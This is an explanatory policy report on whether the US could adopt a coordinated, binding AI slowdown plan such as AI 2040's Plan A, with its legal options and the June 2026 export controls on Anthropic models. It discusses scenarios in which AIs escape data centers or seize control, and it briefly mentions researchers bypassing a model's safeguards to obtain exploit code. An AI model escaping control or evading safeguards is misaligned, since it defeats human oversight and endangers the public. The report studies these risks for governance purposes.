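# How the US government could come to adopt a coordinated, heavily governed AI development plan

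## What the government would be deciding

Several groups of researchers want the United States to deliberately slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence, put the companies that build it under strict public rules, and bring China and other countries into the same limits. A *governed plan* is any US policy that limits the pace of frontier AI development under binding rules and seeks matching limits abroad. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, along with the companies that build them. The US government has no such plan today. Whether it could adopt one depends on who holds office, what legal tools they have, how much they will sacrifice and how soon they act.

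The best-known proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on July 9, 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race between American and Chinese developers ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read that forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement post, *AI 2040*, presents the new scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

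The paper predicts that AI companies will automate their own research within a few years. That would set off an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It would end in *superintelligence*, AI that is better than the best humans at virtually everything, and also faster and cheaper. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened, but the US and Chinese governments do intervene, and it arrives in 2040. The turning point comes in 2029, when a newly elected US president can race, slow down alone, slow down while holding China back, make a deal with China, or shut frontier development down.

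### The five plans

Plan D, for "default", is the race, in which companies automate their research as fast as they can and the government helps them because it fears China will otherwise get there first. Developers still spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety under the scenario's definition, as Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements.

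Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States gives up part of its advantage over China to make room for safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, that the advantage is about six months, so the slowdown can last only a few months. The plan's supplements split this option in two. In plain C, the leading company slows itself by a month or more and the government passes no rules. In "C+", domestic regulation slows development by at least two months.

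Plan B, "fight China", adds measures to hold China back, ranging from very strict export controls to cyber sabotage and physical strikes. The authors have mixed feelings about it because it might buy more time than Plan C but carries a high risk of war.

Plan S, "shut it all down", is a global moratorium on improving frontier AI, lasting at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely. People could keep using existing models. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than their own proposal, but they expect such a moratorium to break down eventually.

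Plan A is a verified deal between the United States and China, later open to other countries, that bans intelligence explosions and lets AI progress continue at something like its historic pace. Four principles govern it, and Kokotajlo ranks them roughly in this order of importance:

- *Buy time.* Governments slow development whenever they need to in order to be confident that it is safe. The time is mainly for *alignment*, the unsolved problem of getting an AI's goals and behavior to match what people want.
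- *Research transparency.* Companies publish what happens in the data centers where they train models, including the methods they use to shape a model's values. Data centers that serve customers stay private, and companies keep the finished models themselves.
- *Wide diffusion.* Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no firm or government holds a monopoly. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two principles.
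- *Reversibility.* If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing capacity they have built since signing it. Otherwise they would start racing again with ten or a hundred times as much as before.

In the scenario, the fourth principle leads the United States to build its new data centers in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's without starting a war.

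All of this depends on *compute*, the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI, because compute is easier to find and count than software. Around 99 percent of it is in large facilities that governments could require owners to declare, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's July interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2037's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That makes *verification* plausible, meaning that each party could check that the others are keeping the agreement. Each country would regulate its own companies; the plan rules out a single world regulator. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the open science but calls the plan only half a deal, because it has plenty of detail on making compute visible and on mutual deterrence but no procedures for the parties to make decisions.

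The table follows Hamamoto's account of the authors' numerical comparison of these options. The comparison assumes that each plan begins in early 2029. "Takeover" means that AIs with goals of their own seize control from people.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
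| D | Races | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C | Leading company slows itself | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+ | Slows down through domestic rules | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| B | Slows down and sabotages China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| A | Makes a verified deal | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| S | Joins a global halt | no estimate | no estimate | under "other" |

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, supplied the estimates of time and safety, and he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. The estimates also come from people who advocate one of the options in the table. Readers can still use them to compare the order of the options and the size of the gap between a few extra months and a few extra years.

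The five lettered plans present a government with fewer decisions than they seem to. Plan D and plain Plan C require no new law, since the companies set the pace in both. Plan B limits China by force, while a governed plan seeks matching limits. Domestic rules like those in Plan C+ become a governed plan only if Washington also asks other countries to match them. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the US adopting rules at home and then approaching China.

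The AI Futures Project leaves out at least one serious option, which is nationalizing the AI companies. A commenter on the project's announcement asked why the government would not simply take the companies over, given that voters are angry at them and candidates are trying to outdo each other. The commenter pointed to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, and to past nationalizations. A president who has decided that the companies are too powerful may find nationalization simpler to promise than a treaty with Beijing.

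### How much political will each plan needs

Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote AI 2040, used the same letters in an earlier scheme. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans, A to E, by the *political will* they require, meaning the willingness of those in power to accept a measure's drawbacks. For each plan, he asks how much lead time developers would have for putting safety ahead of speed.

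Greenblatt's Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months over competitors, which it uses to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI systems. In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge of the company is interested, and a small internal team does what it can with a limited share of the compute. Plan E assumes even less willingness to act.

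The two sets of plan letters do not match exactly. AI 2040's Plan B is about fighting China, while Greenblatt defines his plans by how much time the US government obtains, by whatever means. His scheme is more useful for thinking about politics because it shows where the big steps are. Moving from Plan C to Plan B requires the US government to act, and moving from B to A requires foreign governments to act too. Each step increases the available time several-fold, so a campaign that aims for Plan A but raises only half the necessary political will should not expect to get five years, half of Plan A's time.

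Political will is also distinct from public approval. Kokotajlo says that large parts of the public are already very much against AI. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. He told 80,000 Hours that in these games the public is usually very angry but doesn't accomplish much.

### The political story in AI 2040

The scenario's first political step is an AI Transparency Act, which Congress passes in 2027. Kokotajlo describes the act as worthwhile but too small to change the situation, and the companies keep racing.

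In the scenario, the data centers under construction in 2028 cost twice the US military budget, and AI has begun to affect the labor market. AI therefore becomes the leading subject of that year's presidential election, and the candidates debate the five plans. Whoever wins carries out the policy he or she campaigned on.

In 2029 the new president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation. China accepts. Its leaders have been worrying about job losses, unrest, rogue AI and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Owners of large data centers and their suppliers then declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops for about six months while engineers install devices to verify that it has stopped; customers can keep using existing models. By the end of the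 year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI compute, and most of the world has joined the Consortium, as it is by then called. Research resumes in 2030 under the four principles. A second pause follows in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts.

The months around the 2028 election are a *policy window*, a limited period in which a measure can pass because attention, a ready proposal and political conditions coincide. The same events unfold in a less orderly way in the tabletop exercises. In many of them, the players representing presidents let the situation get out of control, then reverse course after a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. A typical example is an AI escaping from its data center. Washington and Beijing then agree to unplug the AI systems, but usually after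 the *point of no return*, when a governed plan could no longer achieve its purpose even if the government wanted it.

Another exercise began with the United States and China having informally agreed that they wanted something like Plan A, and left the players to work out the terms. They settled on a cruder version, which restricted the compute for AI development but left out research transparency. A couple of years later, a new administration took office, lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence, and the AIs took over. The agreement lacked *durability*, the chance that a decision survives later presidents, Congresses and courts. These games start from the organizers' own assumptions, so they can't be used to estimate how often such outcomes would occur in the real world, but they show many ways a decision could come late or fail to last.

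Kokotajlo says everything in the 2027–2030 scenario is a prediction except the key recommendations, which are the president's choice of a deal, the inspections, the pause and the four principles. The predictions include the weak transparency law and the AI-dominated election, though he thinks events will probably move somewhat faster than in the scenario. China's acceptance is a conditional prediction, based on what the authors think Beijing would do if Washington made the offer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains that the story requires America to act wisely, while every other country has to behave believably.

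Kokotajlo concedes that they could have marked the line more clearly. His own comments also cast doubt on the believable part. He told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously now and think time is on their side, and that they will probably not want a deal while this remains true. On the American side, *Additional research for Plan A* lists domestic governance among the parts its authors are especially uncertain about, because it is a social and political question outside their fields.

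### The authors' own odds

None of the six authors expects Plan A to happen. Five gave individual estimates in the supplement that compares the plans, and for Plan A these ranged from 3 to 15 percent, by Hamamoto's account. All five thought Plan D was the most likely course, with Thomas Larsen, who led the project, putting it at 50 percent and Kokotajlo at 30. In late July, less than three weeks after publication, the 80,000 Hours summary gave the authors' odds as 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Because that covers more outcomes than Plan A alone, the higher range doesn't necessarily mean their estimates had risen.

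Kokotajlo did change his own estimate. Lawfare introduced its interview with him, recorded on August 3, as covering what had already led him to do so. The probable cause is an open letter that he brings up himself and calls really encouraging. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it after the scenario came out. It asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo thought that, until then, the companies had basically been saying they would follow Plan D. If the letter is the reason, he will have raised his odds. He had also told 80,000 Hours that he was encouraged by how fast a government could change course, because the Trump administration had long opposed AI regulation of all sorts and then abruptly used export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic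 model.

### Why some people want this, and why others reject the premise

Supporters of Plan A start from the dangers they expect the AI race to bring. Kokotajlo lists five, the worst first: people lose control of AI systems; a few executives or a president use them to gain unchecked power; rival states go to war rather than be left behind; nearly all jobs disappear; and terrorists get help with biological weapons. He argues that people who dismiss the first danger should still want Plan A because of the second or third. Some of the alarm comes from inside the AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade and saying that his company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Supporters say the plan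 would not require giving up AI's benefits. They expect economic growth under it to be far faster than any in history, and Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035. Supporters don't claim the plan is safe, and its authors' individual estimates of the chance of takeover still range from 19 to 30 percent if governments adopt it.

The most basic objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, or at all. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport holds that view. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he writes that the harms people fear from today's systems are side effects of reckless experiments by companies pursuing a fantasy. In his view, the public could have steady progress without the regulation if those companies followed ordinary safety practice and concentrated on useful products. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute,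 a conservative think tank, doubts the economics. Hamamoto quotes him as seeing no realistic scenario for 50 percent growth in a single year "that isn't really science fantasy".

The objection about growth is less serious than Newport's. Even if growth were much slower than the authors forecast, the case for a deal would still hold, because it rests on the risks of loss of control and concentrated power. But a government that agreed with Newport would have no reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers or to halt training for six months. Alexander accepts this, writing that if all that lies ahead is a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. The authors respond that trends in AI capability and company revenue point to automated AI research within a couple of years. A president would have to decide before this dispute was resolved.

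## What form the decision could take, and how to tell that it has been made

A president could not create a governed plan by signing a single document. Such a plan has at least five legal parts: limits on training, access for inspectors, tracking of chips, funding, and an agreement with China. A president could start on some of these within hours, but others need a vote in both houses of Congress, and the agreement with China may need the votes of as many as 67 senators.

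| Part of the plan | What a president can do alone | What needs a statute | What needs the Senate's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Ask companies to hold back; make them report what they train | A binding cap on training inside the United States | Only a cap that comes from a treaty |
| Access for inspectors | Arrange voluntary visits; require access in federal contracts | Entry to private data centers against the owner's wishes | A treaty right for foreign inspectors |
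| Chip tracking | Attach conditions to exports | Tracking of chips that Americans buy and use at home | Only tracking that comes from a treaty |
| Spending | Move existing funds, within limits | New money | Nothing beyond the Senate's ordinary vote |
| Agreement with China | Make a political promise, or an agreement within existing powers | Any change to US law that the deal requires | A treaty |

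No court has ruled on whether a president may cap the training of AI models, because no president has tried. The first row is therefore a prediction about how judges would read older laws.

### Powers the president already has

No statute clearly gives a federal agency the power to limit how much computing power an American company uses to train a model. A president acting without Congress would have to stretch a law written for something else, and the Supreme Court has limited how far a president can do that. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. In 2022, in a case about power plants, it ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. Halting training at the leading AI companies would almost certainly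 be such a question.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials for national defense and collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the last of these powers to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. Such reports would be useful groundwork, since officials can't limit training they don't know about. Using the act to keep chips away from large training runs would be much bolder because it would stop production under a law meant to promote it, and the companies would sue.

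Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Congress later amended the act to protect "informational materials", which may include an AI model and its answers. Partly for that reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judges the act an even weaker basis than export controls for restricting foreigners' access to AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not allow presidents to impose tariffs. A company that trains a model in Texas for American customers would argue that the act does not apply to it.

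Export controls are the strongest of the existing tools. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which technologies need a license before anyone sends them abroad or releases them to a foreigner inside the United States. Commerce already restricts sales of advanced chips to China this way, and it could probably require foreign buyers of other chips to prove where the chips are. But the act gives the government little power over American citizens who train a model on American chips in an American data center.

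Congress could fill most of these gaps, though the Constitution also limits Congress. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left little room to regulate models that anyone can download. A cap on computing probably raises fewer speech problems than a ban on publishing. Plan A's research transparency raises a property problem, because the Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so companies forced to publish their methods might demand compensation.

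The Fourth Amendment would limit inspections, because it protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997. Congress passed a separate act in 1998 to let international inspectors into private American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. Congress would also have to provide the money, since a president can't simply order the Treasury to pay. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. That is a small amount compared with what the companies spend.

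### An agreement with China

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A *congressional-executive agreement* needs ordinary majorities in both houses. A *sole executive agreement* needs no vote, but the president can promise only what the president already has the power to deliver. A president can also make a political commitment, which has no legal force.

A 1961 law bars the United States from taking on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. President Nixon used both routes in 1972 for nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. The Senate approved one as a treaty, and both houses of Congress approved the other. Nobody has settled whether AI data centers are armaments, and opponents of an AI deal would raise the question.

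Even a treaty might not bind the companies. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that a president can't give them that force by order. Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own companies, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before a deal with Beijing could stop an American training run.

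### June 2026

Presidents can still do a great deal before anyone challenges them in court. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Officials had planned on 90 days, according to press accounts summarized in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order expressly bars reading this as authority for mandatory licensing.

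A week later Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

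The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the view of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

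Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs a license, without public rulemaking. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that none had been so broad.

The legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. The government's best reply is *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review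 considers that a stretch, since export rules let companies share finished software with foreigners inside the United States even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward to the source code. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible for the weights themselves but much less clear for ordinary use.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future presidents therefore have a power that has worked once but that no court has upheld or struck down.

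On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on July 1. It had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back.

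The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked it to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared the general release on July 8.

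### Whether this was licensing

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now do the work of a licensing agency, whatever the order calls it, because they decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Center is a progressive think tank, but the libertarian Cato Institute published much the same argument in Juan Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than open licensing because companies get no published standard, no written reasons and no appeal. Both papers call for Congress to replace it with a statutory process. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but still had not published it in mid-October, when Adam Conner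 (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

However, the controls applied to one company for 18 days, and the government reportedly had no plans to extend them to other models with similar abilities. OpenAI described its own limited release as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Big companies may also cooperate out of self-interest. Just Security's chokepoint essay suggests that they can borrow the government's authority and keep smaller rivals out by helping the White House choose trusted partners. It also argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory system that had no plausible basis in statute.

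The critics have the stronger argument, at least for models with serious hacking abilities. After June 12, a company that released such a model over the government's objection would be taking an enormous risk. But even if the system is licensing, it is far from a governed plan. The government restricted who could use the models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training their successors or ask other countries to do anything.

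A system that relies on threats also needs courts to uphold them, and Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows that they may not. In February and March 2026, the administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. In April, a court refused to suspend the designation immediately, citing the risk of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that national security was "not a blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's supporting record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*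 (2026). Limits would be more likely to last if the president applied them to every frontier company and published the evidence first.

### How long each form lasts

An executive order is the quickest way to make the decision and the easiest to undo. President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in office, including the 2023 order on AI. Presidents keep orders they find useful, such as Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on the intelligence agencies, which was still in force decades after he left office. But an order that slowed down a major industry would have powerful opponents from the start.

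Regulations take longer to write but are not much safer from reversal. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of chips and model weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* said companies should start preparing because enough of the rule would probably survive, given that the threats it addressed had not changed. Four months later, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. But the Trump administration had made no major revisions to Biden's older controls on advanced chips by late August 2026, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Those controls restricted China, which the new administration also wanted to do. The newer rule also limited exports to many friendly countries, and Trump officials thought it would stifle American companies.

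A statute is harder to remove, because a repeal must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds override. A president can still decline to enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the delay several times while he looked for a buyer. A law that slows AI development would need to let people outside the administration enforce it, for example by giving states or citizens a right to sue.

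International agreements have a poor record when they rest on the president alone. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was a political commitment. Most members of Congress opposed it, but Senate Democrats blocked the vote to reject it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. Plan A puts a great deal of effort into verification, but the Iran deal had good verification and failed because a new president did not want it.

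The Paris climate agreement is a slightly more encouraging case. President Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate. President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement allowed no notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required another year's wait, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, and President Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025. The exit clause kept the United States formally inside for more than three years after the first announcement, but Trump stopped carrying out the American commitments as soon as he made it. The agreement survived because nearly every other country stayed, whereas a deal that depends on two rivals would have no other members to sustain it if one left.

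Treaties are much harder to make than executive agreements but not much harder to leave. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did in 2023 when it barred any president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. A governed plan would be most durable if a statute bound the companies, the agreement required a long notice period before withdrawal, and Congress similarly barred the president from withdrawing alone.

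AI 2040 estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Dave Friedman's critical newsletter essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 23 percent over a presidential term. But the risk would probably vary, because a deal that began in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. The United States left both the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement after a change of president, so 48 percent looks fairly optimistic.

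### Who would run it

Friedman's main complaint about the scenario is that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." The new president gets control of the AI companies very quickly, even though private companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts hear the lawsuits, and the states have a say over energy and construction.

He also argues that a government's capacity varies by task. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but bad at independent auditing, while the United States has strong courts and private expertise but is slow to direct companies. In his reading, Plan A gives each country the other's strengths just when it needs them. The timetable makes this worse. Friedman notes that the scenario goes from prototypes to almost complete accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years, although the project's own assessment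 lists core verification work as not started or not on track.

The authors answer that the government needn't employ all the experts itself. Independent evaluators, academics and rival developers can look for problems when research is done in the open. Friedman accepts that this would reduce the knowledge an agency needs, but replies that outsiders can't supply legal authority, settle disputes or enforce a decision.

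The events of June 2026 give some support to both of them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had hired no experts and done no preparatory work, and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. Yet the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards within weeks, and Anthropic has since promised staff and computing power for more government testing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but the models were already offline by then, and officials had no formal process for hearing outside experts before acting. More openness would have improved the executives' evidence, but the government would still have needed a procedure for using it.

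The Wilson Center's audit of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan supports the same conclusion. Of 103 recommendations, it found seven with a completed public output and 54 partly implemented. Agencies did better on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document than on those that required construction, appropriations, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. A governed plan needs at least appropriations and that agreement.

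Friedman's objection is strongest against the scenario's speed. It is weaker against a simple halt, because stopping training runs takes less skill than supervising them for ten years. A president with the legal power could plausibly stop the largest runs long before any agency was ready to decide which ones should resume.

### A checklist

A president could announce a governed plan in a speech, an executive order or a joint statement with China's leader. These questions help to show whether the government has adopted one:

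- *Binding force.* Would a company break the law by ignoring the limit, and does the limit cover training as well as release? The June 2 order fails on both counts. The June 12 letter was binding, but only on access to two models.
- *Money.* Has Congress appropriated funds for the purpose? The June 2 order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is standard wording and pays for nothing.
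- *Staff.* Which agency is in charge, and has it filled the posts? A hiring target doesn't count.
- *Inspection rights.* Can officials enter a data center when its owner objects, and check which chips are there and what they are doing?
- *Penalties.* What happens to a company that cheats, and who can impose the penalty if the president would rather not?
- *A counterpart abroad.* Has China, or at least another country with major AI developers, accepted matching limits and a way for Americans to check them? None of the June measures had one.

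## How drastic measures become politically possible

Governments sometimes adopt measures they had rejected a few months earlier, as the Trump administration did when it restricted Anthropic's models. Political scientists have studied such reversals since the 1980s, first mainly in the United States and later in many other countries. They can't predict when a much larger reversal will come, but their work gives a fair idea of the conditions it would require.

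### Theories of sudden change

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon published what is now the most widely used account of major policy change. In his account, problems, proposals and politics (whether those in power have a motive to act) develop separately, so officials rarely notice a problem, ask for solutions and then choose the best one. Major change happens only when a problem, a proposal and a political motive to act meet in a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

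The main difficulty is timing, because attention can shift to a new problem overnight, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. Specialists circulate and revise drafts until the idea looks technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to the public and at least some elected officials, a process Kingdon called "softening". Advocates then wait for a problem they can attach their solution to.

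If Kingdon is right, an AI crisis would produce a governed plan only if one had already been written, because officials would use whatever they had. They did roughly that in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used the kind of letter it had used to block chip sales. Plan A came out only a month later and still needs a lot of softening, starting with the American data centers in Mongolia. Publishing it early may also help because, as Cairney and Zahariadis note, officials may give a problem lasting attention only once they know a solution exists.

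Later researchers divided the window in two. In the Brookings Institution report *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) describes an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal come together, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. A president could put a governed AI plan on the agenda with one speech and then fail to get it through the Senate.

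Thomas Birkland, who studied the disasters that are supposed to open these windows, defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The word "potential" matters because many disasters change nothing. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites research finding that windows tend to come from accumulated experience of a problem rather than from one-off events. Organized groups also make a difference. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that they often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

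A cyberattack that used AI to black out a large city would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, but slowly rising unemployment would not. An AI that escaped from its data center might not fit either, because the company would probably know first and could choose how to describe it. Birkland's work also suggests that several medium-sized incidents could matter more than one big one if an organized movement were ready to explain them.

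Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy stays the same for decades and then changes all at once. They argue that a small community of specialists and interested companies usually controls an issue, and that a favorable public image protects this control, which they call a *policy monopoly*. American nuclear power had one while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents had tied nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. New participants enter at such times, and if one institution turns them away, they can try another, such as a court or a state legislature.

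The change can then be very large. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) recounts this history and compares the process to a sandpile, where a landslide may follow a heavy blow or the slow addition of single grains.

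For AI, this theory predicts years of minor rules followed by a burst of major ones, when the public stops thinking of AI mainly as a source of growth and an advantage over China. The institutions that Congress creates during such a burst tend to outlast the public's interest, which is encouraging. But the theory doesn't predict what newcomers to AI policy will want. They could break the AI companies' hold on policy and use their new power to protect jobs.

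All three theories explain the past better than they predict the future. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge complaints that researchers apply Kingdon's framework loosely and don't share definitions of its terms. An advocate of the framework can nearly always find a policy window somewhere. Still, according to all three theories, alarm is not enough to make drastic measures possible, and much of the useful work happens before anyone is paying attention.

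### From AI's effects to political demand

People who are angry about AI don't necessarily want a heavily governed development plan. Most have more immediate complaints, which politicians can usually satisfy without regulating frontier training.

Concern about job losses is probably the quickest way to get Congress's attention. Signé reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what members of Congress attended to when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. But workers who have lost jobs to AI are likely to want income, retraining or a rule against replacing people. Congress could tax automation or extend unemployment benefits while companies kept training larger models. The link to a governed plan is indirect. Slower AI progress would give workers more time to adjust, and a candidate could include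 both a slowdown and help for workers in the same platform.

Harm to children is easier to legislate about, because parents can name a victim and a product. The natural remedies are age limits, safer chatbot design and the right to sue. These are modest compared with halting a training run, and they could draw support from both parties. But they may also reduce the pressure for stronger measures, because legislators who have voted for a child safety law can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Supporters of a governed plan would benefit most if the law also gave an agency the staff and legal power to examine models.

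Electricity bills lead people to oppose data centers, which a governed plan would have to count and inspect. Opponents can take their complaint to state utility commissions and local governments, which can delay construction. But when a county refuses a data center, the company usually builds it in another county or abroad. A company can also end the complaint by agreeing to pay for its own power plant, and it can then go on training AI models.

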